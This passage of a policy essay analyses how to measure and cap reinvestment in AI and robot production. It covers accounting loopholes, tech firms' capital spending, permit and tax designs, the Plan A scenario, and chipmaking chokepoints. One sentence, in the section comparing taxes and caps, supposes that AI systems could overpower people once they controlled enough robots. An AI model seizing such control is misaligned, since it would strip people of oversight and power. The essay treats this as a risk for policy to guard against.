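Annualized revenue is a poor denominator because companies calculate it by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year. 董 reports in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* that OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualized figure it forecast for the end of the year. A company growing that fast could double its allowance under a cap by choosing the annualized figure.

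When a firm keeps what it makes, its reinvestment rate depends on the internal price it puts on those goods. In the table, Halden's rate falls from 50% to 42% if it values the 10,000 robots it keeps at their production cost of $12,000 each. Tax authorities face the same problem when one part of a company sells to another, and they usually ask what an unrelated buyer would have paid. This method works for robots that are also on sale to others, but it is harder to apply to a chip that a company designs and uses only in its own data centres.

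Leasing can reduce a company's measured investment even further. If Halden sold its 10,000 new robots to a finance company and rented them back, and also leased the building and power supply, its own investment would be zero, even though the factory would contain the same machines. A regulator would have to find the finance company and link its robots to the factory that uses them, without counting them for both the owner and the tenant.

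A firm could also lower its rate by adding an unrelated business. If Halden bought a supermarket chain with $600 million of value added and no new investment, its rate would fall from 50% to 25%. Reports would therefore have to separate activities within a company, such as Amazon's shops and its data centres.

### Money from outside

Now suppose Halden borrows $900 million and equips three more factories with robots from competitors. Its investment rises to $1,200 million, or 200% of its value added. A 50% cap on reinvested earnings would not stop this, because Halden would be using only $300 million of its own money. Halden could also get around the cap by paying all its earnings to its owners and letting them buy new shares with the cash. A cap would have to compare all new capital, whoever paid for it, with output.

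An economy that does not borrow abroad cannot invest more than it produces, so Halden's loan must be funded by output that somebody else did not consume. If the lenders are ordinary households and firms, the loan is seed investment. A useful report would show seed investment separately from reinvestment, because the two affect growth differently.

Some of the largest technology companies already spend more on capital than their operations bring in. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion in operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs, for the 12 months to September. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion, so it must have spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sales and incentives. The Alphabet and Meta figures below come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, which also reports that Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive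 in the third quarter, at about $18.6 billion. The Anthropic figures come from Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

| Company and period in 2026 | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) | Spending as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 12 months to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% |
| Alphabet, third quarter | 42.3 | 51.4 | 122% |
| Meta, third quarter | 32.8 | 34.9 | 106% |
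| Anthropic, first half | 3.9 | 0.5 | 12% |

These figures differ from the reinvestment rate of automated production because people still do much of the work at all four companies, and because operating cash flow leaves out wages, which makes it smaller than value added. Meta's spending was 106% of its cash flow but only 54% of its sales. One-off items also affect the figures. Alphabet's would have been 108% without the $5.2 billion it paid towards an EU fine.

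Large technology companies are clearly reinvesting a growing share of their cash. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Their combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. 王 notes that the rating agency S&P expects combined free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 for a group of six companies that includes these four.

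OpenAI depends on outside money even for its running costs. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, more than twice its revenue. That excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) points out. These figures also don't give a reinvestment rate, because they do not separate research from serving customers. If half the costs went on research and research counted as investment, OpenAI would be investing slightly more than its entire revenue, even without counting any spending on buildings.

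Anthropic's 12% is low because it rents most of its computing, so the chips are in other companies' accounts. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, but Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which it cannot cancel. Anthropic can also draw on outside money. It has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The amount it holds is about 33 times its operating cash flow for the half-year.

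Suppliers sometimes finance the equipment themselves. Notes worth $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A company can then use chips long before it pays for them. A cap on cash spending would apply years late, so a report should record equipment when it arrives.

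### What companies and governments already report

Listed companies publish their accounts quickly. On October 29, Amazon published its results for the quarter that ended on September 30. Private companies don't have to publish theirs. Journalists learned OpenAI's third-quarter revenue from someone familiar with its report to investors, and The Information published the figure in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

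Published accounts are seldom detailed enough to measure the reinvested share. Amazon's planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 covers robots, semiconductors and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet gives a little more detail, reporting that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter.

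Companies also define capital spending differently. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compared the filings of five large firms and found that Microsoft includes certain leases, Meta adds repayments on them, and Oracle leaves out chips that its customers supply. When a cloud company rents from a smaller data-centre firm, it records the rent as a running cost, not capital spending. The smaller firms they examined, together with Elon Musk's xAI, invested about $38 billion in 2025, a tenth of the five large firms' total. Wachter and Wachter consider the remaining differences in definition small compared with the growth in spending. The data are therefore good enough to detect a boom, but under a cap, a firm near its limit would have a strong incentive to choose the definition that gave the lowest figure.

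Official statistics fill some of the gaps.

| Source | What it covers | How often | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national accounts | Investment by type of equipment and building | Quarterly, after about a month | Automated producers are not separate |
| Detailed US input-output tables | Purchases between about 400 industries | Every five years; the 2017 tables came out in 2023 | Far too late for a cap |
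| US power-plant survey | Generators at plants of 1 megawatt or more | Yearly, with monthly updates | Little on who uses the power |
| EU data-centre database | Floor area, power and energy use at sites with 500 kilowatts or more of IT equipment | Yearly | No count of AI chips; public figures are national totals |
| International Federation of Robotics | Industrial robot installations by country and industry | Yearly, in the following autumn | Does not separate robot makers from other machinery firms |

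Annual figures would quickly go out of date in a fast takeoff. If the number of robots doubled every year, a count taken at the end of December and published in September would show only about 60% of the robots that existed by then. The US national accounts are published quickly enough, but their figures for capital by industry mostly assign assets to the industry of the owner, so robots that a factory rents from a finance company may be counted under finance.

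Energy surveys have similar gaps. The US government knows the capacity and location of nearly every sizeable generator, but it surveys energy use in manufacturing only every four years. A robot factory could open and double in size between surveys.

### Attempts to measure AI's productive capacity

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper published by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, proposes that governments measure the AI sector directly through "AI satellite accounts", extra tables alongside the main national accounts. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper puts the US AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025 and compares three measures of its growth. Spending on compute rose 143%, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year, because newer chips do more per dollar. Quality-adjusted output, which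 also accounts for better algorithms, grew by about 2,270%.

A reinvestment rate would need to measure both spending and output in current prices, so it could not use the quality-adjusted output figure. Quality-adjusted output grew about 24-fold in 2025 while spending on compute grew 2.4-fold, so the ratio of spending to output would have fallen by 90% during an investment boom.

The reinvested share for 2025 can be estimated very roughly in current prices. Compute spending of $219 billion is 88% of the sector's $250 billion output, and the $381 billion that Wachter and Wachter's five firms spent on capital is 152% of that output. The larger figure includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres outside the United States, and people rather than robots built nearly all of this capacity. Neither ratio is good enough for enforcing a cap, but both are consistent with a sector that puts nearly all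 of its output into growth.

The Peterson paper also recommends that statistical agencies work with companies to improve basic data, including data on how companies divide compute between training new AI systems and running existing ones. That split would help in measuring the reinvestment rate, because training is closer to investment and much of the remaining compute serves customers.

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* lists indicators to watch. It treats investment, the capabilities of AI systems and the number of firms using them as leading signs of AI's effects, and productivity as a lagging one. Its charts of training compute and private funding use data from Epoch AI and the company Quid, so official figures of this kind would be new.

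Wachter and Wachter use investment to work out what companies expect. They assume that firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the spending forecast for 2027. Allowing for further jumps, they estimate that AI would add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to US growth by 2030 and make up 8 to 39% of the economy. These estimates depend on the companies being right. Telecoms firms also invested heavily in the late 1990s, at a peak of about 1.5% of GDP, and much of the capacity they built then lay idle. For a regulator, the share of investment going to AI is more useful than the growth forecast. Wachter and Wachter put the five firms' spending at 3.3% of US private investment in 2022 and 13.7% in 2026, though that spending includes investment outside the US.

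### Counting money or counting machines

A reporting rule could count machines instead of money. Halden kept 10,000 of its 50,000 robots, so its rate in robots is 20%, regardless of how it values them or who owns them on paper. Physical counts also capture growth from falling prices. If AI chips halved in price, a data-centre firm with steady value added could install twice as many each year while still investing 30% of that value added.

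Machines of the same kind can differ greatly in capability. Amazon is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to D'Innocenzio, or roughly 2.3 million a year. To compare that with another company's total, a regulator would need to know which models each company installed and convert the counts to *H100-equivalents*, which express a chip's processing capacity as a multiple of that of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip. Robots have no agreed unit of this kind, so a humanoid that can only stack boxes would count the same as one that can assemble motors.

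Megawatts are easier to compare, and a large power connection is hard to hide, but a megawatt supports more computing each year as chips improve. Factory floor area is the weakest measure, because it does not reflect what equipment the factory holds or how long it runs. Operating hours matter a lot in Binder's model, so any count of machines should include them.

Robots, chips and megawatts have no common unit except price, so a single rate for the whole automated sector has to be in money. A money total also includes machines that nobody thought to list. If firms switched from humanoids to some new kind of factory equipment, a count of humanoids would fall, but the money total would still include spending on the new equipment. Physical counts seem better for tracking growth, and money totals are useful for finding what those counts leave out.

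### A minimal quarterly report

A workable report could apply to every company, listed or private, whose sites exceed a set number of chips, robots or megawatts. For each kind of activity it would give:

- value added, the hours worked by staff, and the hours the machines ran
- new chips, robots, power supply, factories and mines in use, in money and in physical units, with the owner of anything leased
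- machines retired and major repairs
- robots and chips made, divided into those kept, sold to other producers and sold to households
- the sources of the money: own earnings, loans, new shares, supplier credit and customers' advance payments
- research spending and the division of compute between training and other uses
- sales within the company, and how it set the prices
- orders and leases that have not yet begun, with delivery dates

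Orders and leases would give the earliest warning of new capacity. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and some do not start until 2031. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, about 18 times its capital spending in the third quarter. Meta is funding 20% of the $41 billion cost of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them only in 2028 and 2029, as Fitzgerald explains. A regulator that waited for the capital spending or the rent to appear in a company's accounts would often learn of new capacity after it was built.

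Most of the money figures already exist inside companies, and large listed firms publish accounts within a month. Staff hours measured on a consistent basis and buyers' use of robots would be harder to report. Sellers often do not know how their robots are used, so producers would also have to report their purchases, and the regulator could match these with the sellers' reports. Companies would object to revealing orders and chip counts to competitors. The EU's data-centre rules offer a possible compromise, since operators submit figures for each site but the public sees only totals. Checking whether the reports are true would require inspections or other evidence from outside the company.

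## What form could a limit take?

A government that wanted to slow automated production could cap the share of output that owners reinvest. It could also cap the number of robots and chips, limit how fast that number grows, tax new capacity, or make owners give part of their output to the public. These designs can have the same effect at first but very different effects once the machines improve.

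### Five designs compared

In the one-good economy, each robot builds 0.65 robots a year, 6% of robots wear out each year, and the stock doubles in 1.2 years if owners reinvest everything. Suppose engineers find a way for robots to build twice as fast.

| Design | Setting | Doubling time at first | Doubling time once robots build twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the reinvested share | 50% of gross output | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
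| Cap on numbers | Four times today's stock | 1.2 years, until growth stops after 2.3 years | 0.6 years, until growth stops after 1.1 years |
| Cap on growth | 30% a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Tax on new capacity | 100% of the price, with the revenue spent on consumption | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| Required payout | 50% of gross output, all of it consumed | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |

Only the cap on growth still holds the doubling time at 2.6 years. The cap on numbers has no effect until the stock reaches the ceiling, and then it stops growth. Both caps apply to the number of machines, so neither limits what each machine can do. If every robot did twice as much work, output would double without any extra permits.

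The share cap, the tax and the payout give the same figures because the table assumes that owners reinvest all they can. Suppose they would reinvest only 40% of gross output anyway. The share cap then changes nothing, and the stock still doubles every 3.5 years. Under the tax, if owners still spend 40% of output on expansion, half of that goes to the treasury and the doubling time rises to about ten years. The payout might change nothing, since owners could fund it by consuming less.

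The effect of a payout also depends on what the public does with the money. If households put a fifth of it into new robot factories, the reinvested share rises from 50% to 60%, and the stock doubles in 2.1 years. Like a share cap, a payout rule would have to cover outside finance.

### When a tax errs less than a cap

If a government knew exactly what robots were worth to buyers, a tax and a cap would have the same effect. It could tax each robot $200,000 and firms would buy, say, 80 million, or it could issue 80 million permits and their price would settle at $200,000. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two differ when the government guesses wrong. Under a tax, firms buy more or fewer robots than the government expected, while under a cap the error changes the permit price instead.

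Let *c* be how fast the value of one more robot to its buyer falls as the number of robots rises, and *h* how fast the harm from one more robot rises. If both change at a steady rate, the losses compared with the ideal number of robots are related by

loss from the tax / loss from the cap = (*h*/*c*)²

The tax therefore errs less if *h* is smaller than *c*, and the cap errs less if *h* is larger.

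For example, suppose the value of an extra robot falls by $1,000 with every additional million robots, and the government aims for 80 million robots using either a $200,000 tax on each one or a cap. If buyers value every robot at $50,000 more than the government expected, they buy 130 million under the tax, while under the cap the number stays at 80 million and the price of a permit rises to $250,000. If the harm from an extra robot rises by only $250 per million, the ideal number is 120 million, so the tax allows 10 million too many and the cap 40 million too few. If the harm rises by $4,000 per million, the ideal number is 90 million, so the tax allows 40 million too many and the cap 10 million too few. In both cases, the loss from the worse choice is 16 times the loss from the better one.

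Several considerations favour a cap over a tax for an industrial explosion. If AI systems could overpower people once they controlled enough robots, harm would rise steeply at some number of robots, but nobody knows what that number is. The value of an extra robot might also fall very slowly as more are built, as in Moll and Imas's growth explosion, and a tax set slightly too low could then allow an enormous number of robots. Robots that turn out to be more valuable than expected may also be more capable, and so more dangerous, which would make a large overshoot worse.

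Economists often prefer a carbon tax to a carbon cap for a reason that does not apply to robots. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so a year's mistake does little damage. But if the stock of robots quadruples every year, three-quarters of all robots are less than a year old, so a year's mistake affects most of the stock.

A tax looks better if the aim is to soften job losses, which build up more gradually. It also looks better in the first years, when rushed expansion is expensive and buyers respond less to a misjudged price. A government could combine a tax with a cap by issuing a fixed number of permits and selling extra ones at a very high price, such as $500,000. Robots would then be scarce, but a bad forecast could not push the permit price above that price.

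### Plan A's zones and permits

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to AI that is smarter than people. The participating countries later confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also adopt the fourfold limit on yearly growth in robot and compute production. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Firms want more of both, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The AI Futures Project presents this price and the policy's other effects as predictions.

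Governments usually create special zones to speed up construction. The think tank CFG, for instance, proposes an EU regulation under which every member state would set up compute zones with faster, harmonised rules for AI data centres, energy and security. Plan A would instead use zones to contain industry and make it easier to monitor. This would simplify enforcement, because any AI-run factory outside a zone would break the rules, whatever it made. But someone would still have to decide whether a plant like UBTECH's in Liuzhou, where robots work alongside staff, has to be inside one.

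Plan A describes the limit in detail, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that it is not one of the plan's core principles. Governments in the scenario adopt the limit because growth has become so fast that they fear it will destabilise their countries.

### Fourfold growth or one doubling a year?

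Kokotajlo also describes the limit as about one doubling a year. That is roughly how fast he expects the whole economy to grow under the fourfold limit on production of robots and compute. In the scenario, GDP grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, doubling every 13 or 14 months. Output grows more slowly than the number of machines if land, energy and human work do not quadruple with them. If each 10% increase in machines raised output by 4.3%, quadrupling the machines would raise it by about 85%.

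Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production was already growing that fast. Global AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. The cap would therefore allow robot production to keep growing at its recent pace and computing capacity to grow slightly faster than it does now. If the world made 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and four times as many each year after that, it would make about 260 million in 2032. An American cap of 80 million is well below that. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and these figures support that description.

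In continuous terms, fourfold growth is 1.39 a year. Binder's range for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything is 0.59 to 0.95, so such an economy could not reach the cap by its own efforts. It could exceed the cap only while the ordinary economy supplied much of its new capital. By the earlier equation for seed investment, the automated sector's capital *K* grows at the rate

*g* + *fY*/*K*

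With *g* at 0.6, this is above 1.39 only while *K* is less than about 1.3 times the annual outside contributions *fY*. If seeding is at the generous 13% used earlier and capital is worth three years of output, the cap stops mattering once the automated sector's output reaches about 5% of the ordinary economy's.

The cap could restrain growth for longer for two reasons. First, robots are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so their number could grow faster than the total for a while. Second, Binder's estimate for an economy that has redesigned its factories is 1 to 2 a year, and 1.39 is only near the middle of that range. If the true figure is near the top, the cap would keep restraining growth after the first years. Plan A's predictions seem to depend on something like this, since permits in the scenario stay valuable well into the 2030s.

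The cap would do little to protect jobs in any case. Eighty million robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as 336 million people working 40 hours a week, about twice the American workforce. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37.

The compute cap may be even looser, because a shortage of electricity could keep the number of chips below it for years. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 5 billion of them would need 7,000 gigawatts. Even if chips in 2032 did ten times as much per watt, the same computing power would require 700 gigawatts, while all American power stations now produce about 500 on average.

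### How much money would permits raise?

At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would bring in $16 trillion. This assumes that the government sells every permit and that 80 million is the number of robots made in 2032. If 80 million is instead the total stock, and the stock was 20 million a year earlier, firms would need only 60 million new permits and would pay $12 trillion. Compute permits would raise up to another $5 trillion for every $1,000 in the permit price per H100-equivalent.

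Most of the money would go to the public. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the scenario's citizen's dividend at $45,000 per American adult in 2032. Paying that to about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion, more than twice what the federal government now collects in a year. In the scenario, the United States also pays an average of $1,200 a year to some 4 billion adults abroad, excluding China, which would cost another $4.8 trillion. Revenue from the robot permits could cover nearly all of both payments on the higher estimate, so the scenario's figures for 2032 are roughly consistent.

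The $200,000 permit price may even be too low. If Binder's $30,000 robot needed only one permit for its whole life, it would pay for itself in 46 weeks instead of six, and firms would be willing to pay more. The price makes sense only if competition among tens of millions of robots has already greatly reduced the value of their work.

The figures for later years are harder to reconcile. According to Benzinga, the dividend reaches $1 million per person by 2035, which would cost $270 trillion. If US output doubles from today's level to about $65 trillion in 2032 and then grows by 80% a year, it would reach about $380 trillion in 2035, and the dividend would take 71% of it. If people spent the whole dividend on consumption, at most 29% of output would be left for investment. To grow by 80% a year with that level of investment, the economy would need a maximum growth rate of about 2 a year, at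 the very top of Binder's range. The scenario therefore requires extremely productive machines, citizens who invest much of their dividend, or a great deal of income from abroad.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of the debate, also calls the economic projections overly optimistic but suggests the plan would survive much smaller economic effects. That may be true of its safety rules, but the dividend is more fragile because permits have value only while firms want more machines than the cap allows. If robot production tripled each year under a cap that allowed it to quadruple, permits would cost almost nothing and the government would have to fund the dividend another way. It would probably need less money, since slower automation would also put fewer people out of work.

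### Objections to the robot cap

Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, objects that under Plan A a small elite would cap computing and robotics worldwide and create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan creates no central planner, since private companies would keep developing AI, more countries would have a say, and published research would let anyone check the regulators' decisions. This is a reasonable answer on control of research, but Krier is right about the rents, because any cap that holds production below demand lets someone charge more than a robot costs to make. A government can only decide who receives the difference, which goes to the public if it sells the permits and to existing robot makers if it gives them away.

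A limit on robots would also need a definition of a robot. AI chips are fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, far above that of any consumer device, and explains that delays and memory limits make hundreds of small chips a poor substitute for one large one. There is no such gap between robots and other machinery. Driverless lorries, automated cranes and milking machines all do work that people used to do.

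However "robot" is defined, a flat charge per robot would change what manufacturers build. Suppose two ordinary robots cost $30,000 each, and one large robot that does the work of both costs $90,000. The pair is cheaper, but if each robot needed a $200,000 permit, the pair would cost $460,000 and the large robot $290,000. The number of robots would fall while the amount of work they did stayed the same. Regulators could instead charge by capacity if there were an agreed unit for measuring it.

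Dividing the permits between the United States and China could be the hardest part to negotiate. China has about four times as many people and about five times as many industrial robots. If permits were divided by population, China would get roughly 330 million and the United States 80 million, which would slightly shrink China's relative lead. If they were divided by existing robots, China would get about 400 million, and Washington would surely object. A rule that lets every country grow fourfold a year would, in effect, also divide permits by existing stock, since each country multiplies what it already has.

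Chips might make a bargain possible, because most of the world's compute is in the United States. Each country could accept a formula that hurts it on one kind of machine in return for a formula that favours it on the other.

One critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario is that its rules would in practice reflect countries' bargaining power. In a reply, the AI Futures Project largely accepts this. Beyond research transparency and the threat to destroy each other's new chips, nations would "muddle through" case by case, which the reply's author considers better than no agreement. Plan A therefore offers no principle for settling the dispute over permit shares.

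The cap could also arrive too late to soften a large labour shock, since the permit figures are for 2032 and one forecast's median date for the shock is 2031. If permits depend on existing stock, waiting would also give each country a reason to build as many robots as it could before the count. Governments could use a past year as the baseline instead, but humanoid production was so small until recently that small chance differences in early output would determine who got permits worth billions of dollars.

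These difficulties are a good reason to leave robots out of a first agreement. Disputes over definitions and shares could delay limits on AI itself, which the plan treats as more urgent. Robots would also be few at the start, so they could do little to help a country rebuild its chip industry if the agreement collapsed. A country worried mainly about jobs could tax or cap robots at home without waiting for a treaty. Even that might be difficult in the United States, where one party might want a low cap to protect workers and the other a high cap to create wealth.

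### Permits for computing

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose permits for a different purpose. They want companies to use less computing to run AI models, both to lower emissions and to help universities and smaller firms compete with the largest companies. Companies that needed fewer calculations could profit from their efficiency.

Emissions trading schemes commonly give out free permits in two ways. Under *grandfathering*, a company gets a fraction of its past emissions, and the fraction shrinks over time. Under *benchmarking*, it gets an allowance for each unit it produces, such as a ton of steel, based on how much efficient firms emit per unit. Benchmarking would be a poor way to slow automated production, because a robot maker that received permits for each robot it produced could double its allowance by doubling its output. Grandfathering would hold the total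 down but favour whoever had built the most before the scheme began.

A limit on calculations would leave firms free to build robots, power stations and factories, and would encourage them to get more out of each calculation. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which responded to American export controls on chips by developing models that matched leading ones at a fraction of the cost. They count this as a success because they want efficiency. The concern for a government trying to slow takeoff is that such a limit may speed up the software feedback loop.

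### Taxes on automated labour

In April 2026 OpenAI published economic proposals that *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes as a plan for robot taxes and wealth sharing. The proposals include taxing automated labour and moving the tax base from payrolls towards capital gains and corporate income (The Next Web, 2026). A public fund, financed partly by AI companies, would invest in AI firms and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns to citizens. These measures are meant to replace lost wages and tax revenue, and would do little to slow reinvestment.

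A tax on automated labour would have to be very high to have much effect. If the government took $10 of every $30 a robot earned, Binder's $30,000 robot would pay for itself in nine weeks instead of six. A tax on electricity would have even less effect. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a proposed charge of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. For an H100 running all year, including its cooling, the charge would be about $640, or 2% of the $30,000 they give as its price.

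A shift to corporate income tax could even encourage reinvestment. Since 2025, US law has let firms deduct the full cost of most new equipment, and of many new factories, in the first year. Halden, the robot maker in the earlier example, adds $600 million of value and puts $300 million into its new factory. At the 21% federal rate, and ignoring wages and older deductions, it would owe $63 million. If it sold all its robots and built nothing, it would owe $126 million. Capital gains tax also encourages reinvestment, because owners whose company reinvests its profits pay nothing until they sell their shares. Congress could remove much of the tax advantage of reinvesting by making firms spread the deductions over the life of the machines.

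The public fund resembles Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. The public fund's effect on growth would depend on what it bought. Money put into new AI data centres would be seed investment, and only the returns would reach consumers.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a surcharge whenever a company sells the use of an AI model. The tax is named after tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It would be simple to collect from AI companies that sell to the public. But a manufacturer that ran its own model in its own robot factories would not be selling the use of that model, so it would apparently owe nothing until it sold its products. The tax would therefore miss some of the AI that builds more robots.

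Another proposal is a tax that makes each firm pay for the harm its automation does to others. According to Santens (2026) in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, the economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas recommend this tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* because they think companies are in an automation race that none of them can stop alone, even when they know it will hurt them.

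Santens would reduce the tax for firms that pass their gains on through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. A firm that spent its gains on more robots would pay the full tax. Santens wants to protect workers' incomes, but this tax comes closer than any other proposed so far to a charge on the reinvestment rate.

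## Where in the supply chains could a limit be applied?

A government that caps robots or compute has to count the machines, which is hard once finished robots and chips are spread across thousands of sites. Counting is easier at a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain with few suppliers and no quick substitute. Whoever controls that stage can also restrict everything that depends on it. The chip industry has several strong chokepoints, while those in electricity and robotics are weaker.

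### Four narrow stages in chipmaking

Chip plants use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines for the year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110 a year. By October, it admitted that even this would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Customers are eager to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

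Most of the machines go to foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip production. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue from all chips, older and newer, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted by the chip-industry website SemiWiki, says a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. On TSMC's October earnings call, he said the company had nearly 25 projects under construction. Its second plant in Arizona is now receiving its equipment and should start production in the third quarter of 2027.

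AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities. *Advanced packaging* then joins the memory and the processor on a thin layer of silicon, and TSMC does most of this too.

| Stage | Suppliers | Recent output | Speed of expansion | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
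| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | About 65 machines in 2026 | About 30% a year | Netherlands, United States |
| Advanced foundries | TSMC, about 90% | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in 2025 | Three to five years for a new plant | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About $35 billion in 2025 | Shortage expected through 2027 | South Korea, United States |
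| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 70% | 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month in 2026 | Has roughly doubled each year | Taiwan |

The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. The packaging figures come from the market researcher TrendForce, which expects TSMC to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month and other firms to add 50,000 to 60,000. The United States appears in three rows because it can restrict foreign products that rely on American technology, such as ASML's machines, whose light source comes from San Diego.

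### Where a chip limit would work fastest

The bottleneck in AI chip production keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then a shortage of memory. Memory makers have sold all they can produce, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* says the AI build-out is now short of both memory and advanced processor wafers.

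AI companies dominate some of these stages much more than others. According to one Epoch AI estimate, the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. In its later explorer, Epoch puts their share of packaging at 80 to 85%. Phones, computers and network equipment use most of the other wafers.

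A general limit on foundries or lithography machines would therefore affect phone makers first. If the supply of advanced wafers stopped growing, AI designers could outbid other customers and increase their wafer use about eightfold before there were none left to buy. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year in AI computing, that would take about 21 months, or longer if each new generation of chips provided more computing per wafer. A limit on packaging or HBM would affect AI chips almost exclusively.

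A limit on packaging would also work sooner than one applied earlier in the supply chain. Processors leave the foundry's production line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and are packaged about 8 weeks before, so a permit system at the packaging plants could reduce shipments within a couple of months. Stopping sales of lithography machines would take years to have much effect, because existing plants would keep running. ASML has delivered somewhat over 300 EUV machines since 2018. If they all still work, its planned deliveries would raise the total by about 80% by the end of 2028. A ban would prevent that increase but would not reduce current chip output.

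Firms can expand packaging capacity quickly, which makes it a weaker place to apply a limit. TSMC had capacity for about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. Other firms account for more than a quarter of the capacity expected for 2026. Permits would have to cover all of these firms and any new ones.

Advance warning would also weaken a limit by giving buyers time to stockpile. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls closed that market. If each AI chip uses eight stacks, that was enough for almost 900,000 chips.

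### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries.

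A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to bring the rules for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

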